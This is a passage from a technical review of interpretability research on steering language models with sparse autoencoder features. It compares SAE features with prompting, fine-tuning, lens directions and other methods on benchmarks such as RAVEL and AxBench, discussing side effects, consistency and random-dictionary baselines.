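The features for facts came from a test of whether an experimenter can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test with five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities. To change the continent of Paris, for example, an experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but sets the chosen features to their values from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

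The "cause" score is the share of answers about the target attribute that change as intended. The "isolation" score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An edit that does nothing has a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, so it scores about 50% overall. In the original tests on Llama-2-7B, SAEs scored 49% on new entities and 47% on new prompt wordings, no better than making no edit. The best method, which learned a subspace by training for both cause and isolation, scored 60% and 66%.

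Recent SAEs seem to do better. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 72% for one set of SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 70% for cause and 74% for isolation. The 2024 scores came from different models, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

Some attributes may be impossible to separate fully. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble changing a city's country without changing its language, although language and continent were separable. Some of a feature's side effects may therefore come from how the model stores facts rather than from a fault in the SAE.

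*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE benchmarks, adapts the test by training a mask that selects which SAE features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. Hoang and colleagues trained such a mask with country as the target attribute and used the features it selected. In the ReLU SAE, there were 12,900 of these, a fifth of the dictionary. It seems unlikely that so many features specifically represent countries, so the name "fact features" probably doesn't fit the whole set.

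| Outcome | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Enough evidence to analyse | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One axis with two signs | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several directions | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Other low-dimensional structure | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Single directions were rare, at 0.1%, 1.2% and 0.3% of the features with enough evidence. They were slightly more common among the operation features (3 of 239, or 1.3%), but three cases are too few to support a comparison. Hoang and colleagues emphasise the difference in low-dimensional structure, which 14 to 36% of the fact features but almost none of the operation features had.

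The number of contexts may partly explain that difference. Eight effects can span at most eight dimensions, so even eight unrelated effects would pass FEGA's test for "a few dimensions". The operation features were active often enough to supply 64 contexts easily. Most of the excluded fact features, between 40 and 59% of those selected, had fewer than eight contexts, so many of the remaining ones probably had only a few more. Hoang and colleagues treat results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory but still include them in the counts. Repeating the analysis with the same number of contexts for every feature would show how much of the difference remains.

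### What the similarity measure can miss

$C$ gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including tokens that the model would never produce in that context. Suppose that removing a France feature always lowers "France" by 1 logit and also shifts each of Gemma's 256,000 or so other tokens by 0.01, up or down at random. Together, the small shifts have a length of about 5, compared with 1 for the change in "France". $C$ is therefore only about 0.04, even though removing the feature is a very reliable way to suppress "France".

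Two other details could make the measure too high or too low. FEGA, as described, doesn't subtract the average logit, so a shift shared by every token's logit affects $C$ even though it can't affect the probabilities. FEGA also scales every effect to length 1, including very small ones. The direction of a very small effect could be mostly rounding error, because Hoang and colleagues ran the model in a number format with only two or three significant digits, at least for their validation sample.

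The thresholds are also a choice, and a cutoff of 0.70 instead of 0.80 might give more single directions. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only one model, one layer and one dictionary size, and that their claims don't extend to the many undefined cases. Extending the fact experiment to another model would take some work because SAEBench's default RAVEL data are specific to Gemma-2-2B, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes.

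### Consistency in other models

Duan's study of side effects provides a partial check on the other models. He added each feature's decoder direction at the final token, with a strength of 1, in contexts where the feature was strongly active, weakly active or inactive. He measured the cosine similarity between the logit change in each context and the feature's average logit change. Each range below runs between the averages for two groups of features, those he predicted would steer cleanly and those he predicted would not.

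| Model | Layers after the edit | Similarity to the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

These numbers are higher than they would be on FEGA's scale. Similarity to the average is roughly the square root of the average similarity between pairs, so 0.88 corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.77 and 0.2 to about 0.04. Duan also ignored the sign of each similarity, so an effect that reversed completely would still count as consistent. Even the most consistent group, in Pythia-70M, would fall just short of FEGA's threshold for a single direction on average.

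Effects were much less consistent in the two models with many layers left after the edit, as expected if later layers cause the variation. But the models also differ in size, training and SAE type, and a steering strength of 1 may be a large change in one model and a tiny one in another. Steering at several layers of the same model would test this explanation better.

Duan's predictions helped find consistent features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, but not in the two larger models. In Gemma, the supposedly clean features were slightly less consistent than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

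### Variation in steering success

An experimenter may care more about whether steering moves the model's behaviour in the intended direction than about the whole pattern of logits. The best evidence on this question comes from difference-of-means vectors rather than SAE features. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size from sample to sample, and steering was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Braun also cites earlier studies in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some samples.

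The usual measure of success can hide these reversals. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers average the model's tendency to show the behaviour over all test prompts, then measure how fast that average rises with steering strength. If steering moved 70% of prompts by +1 and 30% by −1, the average would rise by 0.4 and the vector would look moderately effective. Reporting the share of prompts that move the wrong way would reveal the reversals.

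Rewording the prompts used to build a steering vector doesn't seem to make its effect consistent. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better when the differences between the positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions. Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour along one coherent direction.

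This explanation may not fully apply to SAE features. A difference-of-means vector can be a poor summary of examples that differ in many ways, whereas an SAE feature's direction is fixed by definition. Later layers could make a feature's effect inconsistent even if its direction represents the concept perfectly.

Other researchers have started to vary the edit with the input. *IDEEA* (2026) describes using one direction for all inputs as a central limitation of standard steering, and proposes choosing a direction to suit each input. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that when an instruction in the prompt changes the model's internal states, the strength of the change varies significantly between token positions, whereas ordinary steering applies a constant strength. Varying the strength alone wouldn't be enough to control copying, because the direction of the required logit change depends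 on which word the prompt contains.

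## How specific is steering with a feature, compared with simpler methods?

Suppose amplifying the refrigeration feature makes a model mention freezers in nine answers out of ten. A prompt that asks the model to mention freezers might do the same, and so might an edit that makes the model repeat "freezer" until it reaches the length limit. To show that the feature gives precise control, an experimenter has to compare its side effects with those of a simpler method that increases freezer mentions by the same amount.

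### Measuring specificity

The experimenter first has to decide what belongs to the target. Amplifying a refrigeration feature should probably raise "fridge" and "chilled" along with "freezer", and activate later features for cold storage, so these changes shouldn't count as side effects. Everything else ought to stay the same, and there are several places to look for unwanted changes:

| Should stay the same | Possible measure | What the measure can miss |
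|---|---|---|
| Other tokens | Change in their probabilities relative to each other | Effects later in the text |
| Other features | Number of later features that change by more than a threshold | Changes in the reconstruction error |
| Unrelated behaviour | Scores on tests unconnected with the target | Behaviour that nobody tested |
| Fluency | A judge's rating, the variety of words, or perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) | Fluent text that is wrong |

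Raw probabilities are misleading for the other tokens, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising "freezer" must lower the rest. It is better to look only at how the tokens outside the target share the remaining probability. If $S$ is the set of target tokens and $p(S)$ is their total probability, define

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(S)} \quad \text{for } v \notin S$$

and calculate the KL divergence between $q$ without the edit and $q$ with it. If the edit changes only the target tokens' logits, the divergence is exactly zero, however large the change.

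For example, suppose "freezer", "oven" and "table" start with probabilities of 1%, 33% and 66%. An edit that changes these to 50%, 16.7% and 33.3% keeps "table" twice as likely as "oven", so its divergence is 0. An edit that changes them to 50%, 45% and 5% raises "freezer" just as much, but its divergence is 0.93.

Side effects usually grow with steering strength, so it is easy to compare two methods unfairly. If one method makes 40% of answers mention freezers with no loss of fluency, and another reaches 80% but garbles half of its answers, the second might be just as fluent if the experimenter lowered its strength until only 40% of answers mentioned freezers.

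Researchers equalize steering strength across methods in several ways. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas et al., 2024) compares methods at the same edit size relative to the original activation, $\lVert h' - h\rVert / \lVert h \rVert$. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) scales each vector until the model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting text, is 0.5 above normal. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), which introduced the AxBench benchmark, tests 14 strengths for each concept and keeps the best.

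Comparing edits of equal size favours directions that the model is sensitive to. This is informative about the directions, but it matters little to someone who can turn up the strength. Comparing edits at equal loss holds one side effect fixed, leaving success and the other side effects to compare. Comparing each method at its best strength is closest to practical use, but the choice of strength depends on how the score weighs success against damage. Arad and colleagues, for instance, chose the strength with the highest ratio of concept-related tokens to perplexity. A curve of side effects against target success is more informative than any single point, if there is room to include it.

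Using one coefficient for every feature is probably the worst option. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a range of coefficients on a 9-billion-parameter model and found that 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 needed a coefficient larger than any in the range. A benchmark that used the same coefficient for every feature would count these as failures, though some may only need a larger coefficient.

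### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Shortly after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more systematically. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 of its features related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research).

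For all 29 features, accuracy stayed reasonably stable at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Within that range, steering often changed the intended behaviour. A feature labelled as a pro-life stance raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%.

The side effects could be as large as the intended effects. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in discussions of age. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature specifically about immigration.

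The pro-life result may reflect a label that is too narrow rather than a faulty direction. Opposition to abortion and to immigration often occur together in political writing, so the feature may represent a broader conservative outlook. Anthropic also suspects that the underlying concepts are correlated. Either way, a user who trusted the label would unintentionally change the model's answers about immigration.

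Another problem with the gender result is that amplifying "awareness" of bias made the answers more biased. The researchers had labelled features by the topics on which they were active, but a feature's topic doesn't determine how editing it will change the answers.

Some features were more useful. Steering with the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature at a strength of 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, with larger reductions for age (17%) and disability (7%). The model remained as accurate on the bias benchmark as before.

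The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. They also steered the model while it read the question, not only while it answered. In a small comparison that the researchers call preliminary, prompting had on-target and off-target effects similar to those of steering. This comparison provides no evidence that editing one feature was more precise than prompting.

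Steering with a feature can also damage a model's other abilities when the feature does what its label predicts. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small chatbot model. The steered model refused more harmless requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a test question, so the lower scores suggest that the edit disrupted something besides refusal.

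### Predicting side effects before steering

A test such as MMLU detects only fairly serious damage. Duan measured a finer side effect, which he calls collateral spread, by counting how many features at a later layer change when he steers with an earlier one. In the steering experiments described earlier, he watched a fixed panel of frequently active features one to four layers after the edit:

$$C = \text{average number of panel features that change by more than } 0.05, \qquad \tilde C = \frac{C}{E}$$

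Here $E$ is the average length of the change in the logits. Dividing by $E$ is meant to make features of different strengths comparable, since a feature with a larger effect on the output usually changes more intermediate features too.

The count doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it measures how widely an effect spreads rather than how specific it is. A refrigeration feature that activates ten later features for cold storage gets the same $C$ as one that activates ten unrelated features. Dividing by $E$ can also give a better score to a less specific edit, because an edit that shifts thousands of irrelevant logits has a large $E$ and therefore a low $\tilde C$.

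He predicted these side effects from how much a feature's decoder direction overlaps with others, how often and how strongly the feature is active, which features are active alongside it, and how large its vocabulary projection is. A direction that overlaps with many others, for example, should disturb more later features. He fitted a linear model to some features and tested it on the rest. He then used the model to rank unseen features by how cleanly they should steer, with both consistency and collateral spread in the score, and compared the top and bottom groups on new text.

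| Model | Rank correlation, predicted and measured $C$ | $\tilde C$, predicted clean | $\tilde C$, predicted messy | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.56 | 3.49 | 4.01 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |

The correlations come from a model that excludes each feature's activation strength. Averaged over eight measures of steering effects, this model's rank correlations were 0.18 to 0.39 higher than those of a model using only activation strength, so its predictors contain information about steering effects.

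The benefit from choosing features this way was modest. The predicted-clean group had 26% less collateral spread in Llama, 13% less in GPT-2, and about 4% less in Gemma and Pythia. Llama's result is the most convincing, because it remained significant after correction for multiple tests and both groups changed the logits by about the same amount. GPT-2's result wasn't significant after the strictest correction, and the difference between its groups shrank when Duan doubled the steering strength.

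He also repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as large. The side effects were still predictable, but the selected features were no longer reliably cleaner. Their remaining advantage was in consistency, not collateral spread. The model, layers and text were the same, so the dictionary alone can change whether the screening works.

### Steering with a lens

The logit lens normally reads a state, but it can also supply a direction for steering. To steer towards "yoga", Bhalla and colleagues raise that token's score in the readout and map the edited scores back to the residual stream. The map back is the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix, $W_U^{+}$. If $e_v$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place of token $v$, the edit is

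$$\Delta h = \delta\, e_v W_U^{+}$$

Apart from the final normalization and a low-rank approximation that they use, this is the solution to a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\Delta h}\; \lVert \Delta h\, W_U - \delta\, e_v \rVert^2$$

The direct effect of this edit comes closest to raising one token's logit without changing the others. An SAE's training objective rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction, not this kind of specificity.

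Bhalla and colleagues compared this direction with a tuned-lens version, SAE features, linear probes and difference-of-means vectors in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic's name appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

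The logit lens and tuned lens generally had the highest success rates at any given size of edit. Among outputs whose coherence was within one point of normal, they succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively. SAE features, probes and difference-of-means vectors needed much larger edits to succeed reasonably often, which usually made the text less coherent. Telling the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

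The test suits the lenses, because it counts appearances of a particular word and a lens direction promotes exactly that word. Several features of the setup also put SAEs at a disadvantage:

- The SAE features came from a search of Neuronpedia's labels, which are often wrong. One feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes promoted beans instead.
- The labels mostly describe when a feature is active, and Arad and colleagues found that features which detect a word often don't promote it.
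- The edit replaced the state with an SAE reconstruction and didn't add the error back. The SAE edits therefore had a substantial size, and probably did some damage, before anyone had changed a feature.

Probes had none of these problems and detected the topics with 100% accuracy, but they also did poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes and difference-of-means vectors had learned coincidental differences between the training sentences.

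The lenses have less of an advantage when the target isn't a word. Steering toward religious or gendered language with them required choosing ten relevant tokens, and the logit lens couldn't be used at all for writing in French. Prompting generally did best on these concepts too, especially French, and none of the other methods worked consistently across models and concepts. An SAE can contain a feature for French, so it may be useful for concepts that a lens can't target.

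### Results on AxBench

AxBench ran a much larger comparison, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had the steered model answer ten instructions in up to 128 tokens each. They used five of the instructions to choose the best steering strength and reported the score on the other five. The steering score is the 0-to-2 combination of concept, instruction-following and fluency ratings described earlier.

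They also tested whether each method could detect its concept in text. The detection score is the probability that a method gives a higher value to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering, 2B (layers 10, 20) | Steering, 9B (layers 20, 31) | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698, 0.731 | 1.075, 1.072 | 0.894 |
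| LoReFT (fine-tuned edit of hidden states) | – | 0.701, 0.722 | 0.777, 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.637, 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | – | 0.637, 0.641 | 0.602, 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.633, 0.509 | 0.630, 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.297, 0.178 | 0.322, 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.177, 0.151 | 0.191, 0.140 | 0.165 |
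| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.166, 0.132 | 0.186, 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095, 0.091 | 0.108, 0.099 | 0.098 |

The comparison between SAE features and ReFT-r1 is the most informative because both steer by adding one fixed direction at one layer. The operation therefore can't explain why ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high. A single direction can steer fairly well, but the SAE directions usually weren't good ones for the concepts tested.

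Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. Probes were among the best detectors but the worst at steering.

Some of the shortfall comes from the labels. If a feature's label is wrong, the SAE scores lower because the feature promotes something other than what the label describes. The trained methods avoid this penalty because they learn from examples written to fit the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one.

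AxBench partly measures specificity. An answer gets a low score if it ignores the instruction or breaks down into repetition, and raising the strength lowered instruction-following for every steering method. But the benchmark doesn't test other behaviours, so a method that makes the model talk fluently about baseball could also shift the model's political opinions and still get full marks.

### Choosing better features

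The published SAE scores underestimate what SAE steering can do. Selecting features by output score, as described earlier, nearly doubled the average score at one layer, although it may also have removed the harder concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found new labels for the features. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users attach tags such as "baseball" to their questions. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, discarded features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32, using 20 instructions per pair and a separately chosen strength for each.

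Features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The comparison favors the SAE, because LoRA was scored on a fixed list of 500 concepts, while the SAE was scored only on the 50 tags its features matched best. The tags are also easier than the AxBench concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. A fair test would train LoRA on the same tags.

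Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose a separate strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen reran 100 random Neuronpedia features with individual strengths and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so the improvement must come mainly from the choice of features and labels.

Their features scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept rating alone, so the remaining gap in the overall score must come mostly from instruction-following and fluency. The features damaged these more than a prompt did. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

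### Steering towards a feature instead of with it

An SAE can also be used to study steering with other directions. Passing a steering vector through the encoder and listing the features that become active can be misleading, and *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why. One reason is that feature activations can't be negative, so the list can't show a concept that the vector suppresses.

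Chalnev and colleagues instead measure how a steering vector changes the generated text. They steer Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, collect many short continuations, run these through the unsteered model and average each SAE feature's activation. They then subtract the averages for unsteered continuations to get the vector's effect on every feature, including effects that appear only after several generated words.

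Their best example is a feature that is active on a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, which usually follow such a date, rather than write about months. The feature whose average activation rose most is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning, so much of the measured effect was neither the labelled concept nor its usual continuation.

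Next they measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, all scaled to do the same damage to the loss, and fitted a linear map from a vector $x$ to its effects $\hat y$:

$$\hat y = xM + b$$

To steer towards feature $j$, they use the column of $M$ for that feature, minus a correction:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

The column $M_j$ is the direction that raises feature $j$ fastest according to the fitted map. The vector $b$ holds the effects that don't depend on the steering direction, presumably including those of the damage itself, and the correction pushes against them. The resulting vector can differ a lot from the feature's decoder direction.

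Chalnev and colleagues steered a model toward nine topics, generating 256 continuations of the prompt "I think" at each steering strength. A judge model rated how well each text met the target and how coherent it was, and the score was the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. Scores near 1 were unattainable because the unsteered model's coherence was only 0.64. At the best strength for each method, the average score was 0.129 for plain SAE features, 0.217 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.360 for the targeted vectors.

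The London topic accounts for part of the difference, with plain SAE steering scoring 0.006 on it and the targeted vector 0.538. Without London, the averages are 0.144, 0.238 and 0.338, so the order stays the same. The targeted vectors scored highest on seven of the nine topics, but on Gemma-2-9B difference of means sometimes scored highest.

These scores don't directly test whether the method can raise one feature without disturbing others, which is its main purpose. A direct test would compare how many unrelated features each method changes at the same level of success. At very high strengths, the London vector produced text entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city. Ratings for mentioning London and for coherence might not detect this side effect.

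### Comparisons from 2026

Newer methods are getting closer to the performance of fine-tuning, but many do so by training the intervention on the task. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adjusts a set of sparse features by gradient ascent to try to make answers match the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks from remembering to creating. It scores the answers using AxBench's method.

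The sparse version had the highest score on five of the six levels. On "understand", it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for difference of means. Applying the optimization to the ordinary dense state gave 0.907, so most of the gain came from the optimization, and the sparse features added a little. On "evaluate", the sparse and dense versions were almost equal, at 1.399 and 1.389.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a "shift adapter" on AxBench's 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, a small but statistically clear difference. LoRA had scored about 0.64 on the same model in the original benchmark. The newer test used shorter answers, different instructions and its own training settings, any of which could have raised LoRA's score. Steering scores from different papers therefore can't be ranked reliably, even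 when the benchmark has the same name and scale.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

All these comparisons ask how well SAE features steer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether the features need to be learned at all. They trained ordinary SAEs and versions with a part fixed at random:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature's decoder direction is random, and only the encoder learns.
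- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when a feature is active are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** decoder directions can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. The causal test was RAVEL, whose isolation score measures specificity. Making no edit gives an overall score of about 0.5.

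| BatchTopK SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

Only the soft-frozen baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper matched trained SAEs on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), although the abstract makes this claim for the baselines in general. The soft-frozen baseline is far from random, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned part. The baselines with fully random parts did clearly worse. The frozen decoder improved on the no-edit score by only about a third to a half as much as the trained SAE did.

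Even so, it is surprising that random decoder directions worked at all. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions to any given concept would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so almost none of them could represent a country or a language on its own. A likely explanation is that much of the effect comes from the trained mask that selects which features to copy. Such masks can select thousands of features, and a combination of thousands of random directions can approximate almost any edit.

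The trained SAEs had a similarly small lead on some of the other tests. Automated labels predicted the activity of their features with an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. When the test used only the best feature for each concept, SAEs with frozen and trained decoders both scored 0.70 at detecting concepts at one sparsity level. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so a random decoder doesn't mean that the features are active at random.

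Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE show that it substantially outperforms the frozen versions. By that standard, RAVEL already provides some evidence in favour of ordinary SAEs, which beat the frozen decoder there by at least 0.10.

### Does successful steering show that a feature is real?

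A feature is "real" here if the model uses the feature's direction to represent the concept. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it doesn't show that the feature is real, because later layers also respond to directions that nobody found in the model's activations. For example, ReFT-r1 learns a direction by training it to produce the concept, and it steers better than most SAE features.

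Two directions with almost nothing in common can have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues compared the edits that different methods made for the same topic and found that the SAE edits were nearly orthogonal to the lens edits, even when both succeeded. Getting the model to mention a topic such as yoga therefore doesn't show whether the model itself uses one of these directions, both for different purposes, or neither.

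Passing a steering test is weaker evidence that a feature is real if arbitrary directions often pass too. In a hypothetical case where 90% of real features and 10% of arbitrary directions pass, passing multiplies the odds that a feature is real by nine. If 60% of arbitrary directions pass instead, the odds rise by only 50%. Arbitrary directions are more likely to pass when researchers search through many features and strengths for a success, or when they use a lenient measure, such as counting a single mention of the topic.

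None of the tests in *Sanity Checks* steers with one feature at a time, so its results don't give that percentage. But its frozen dictionaries would be a good control for measuring it. An experimenter could use the same rule to choose the best feature for each concept from a trained SAE and from one with a frozen decoder, then adjust the steering strengths until both produce the concept equally often. If the trained features then disturbed fewer other tokens, features and behaviours, that would be evidence that training had found directions the model uses.
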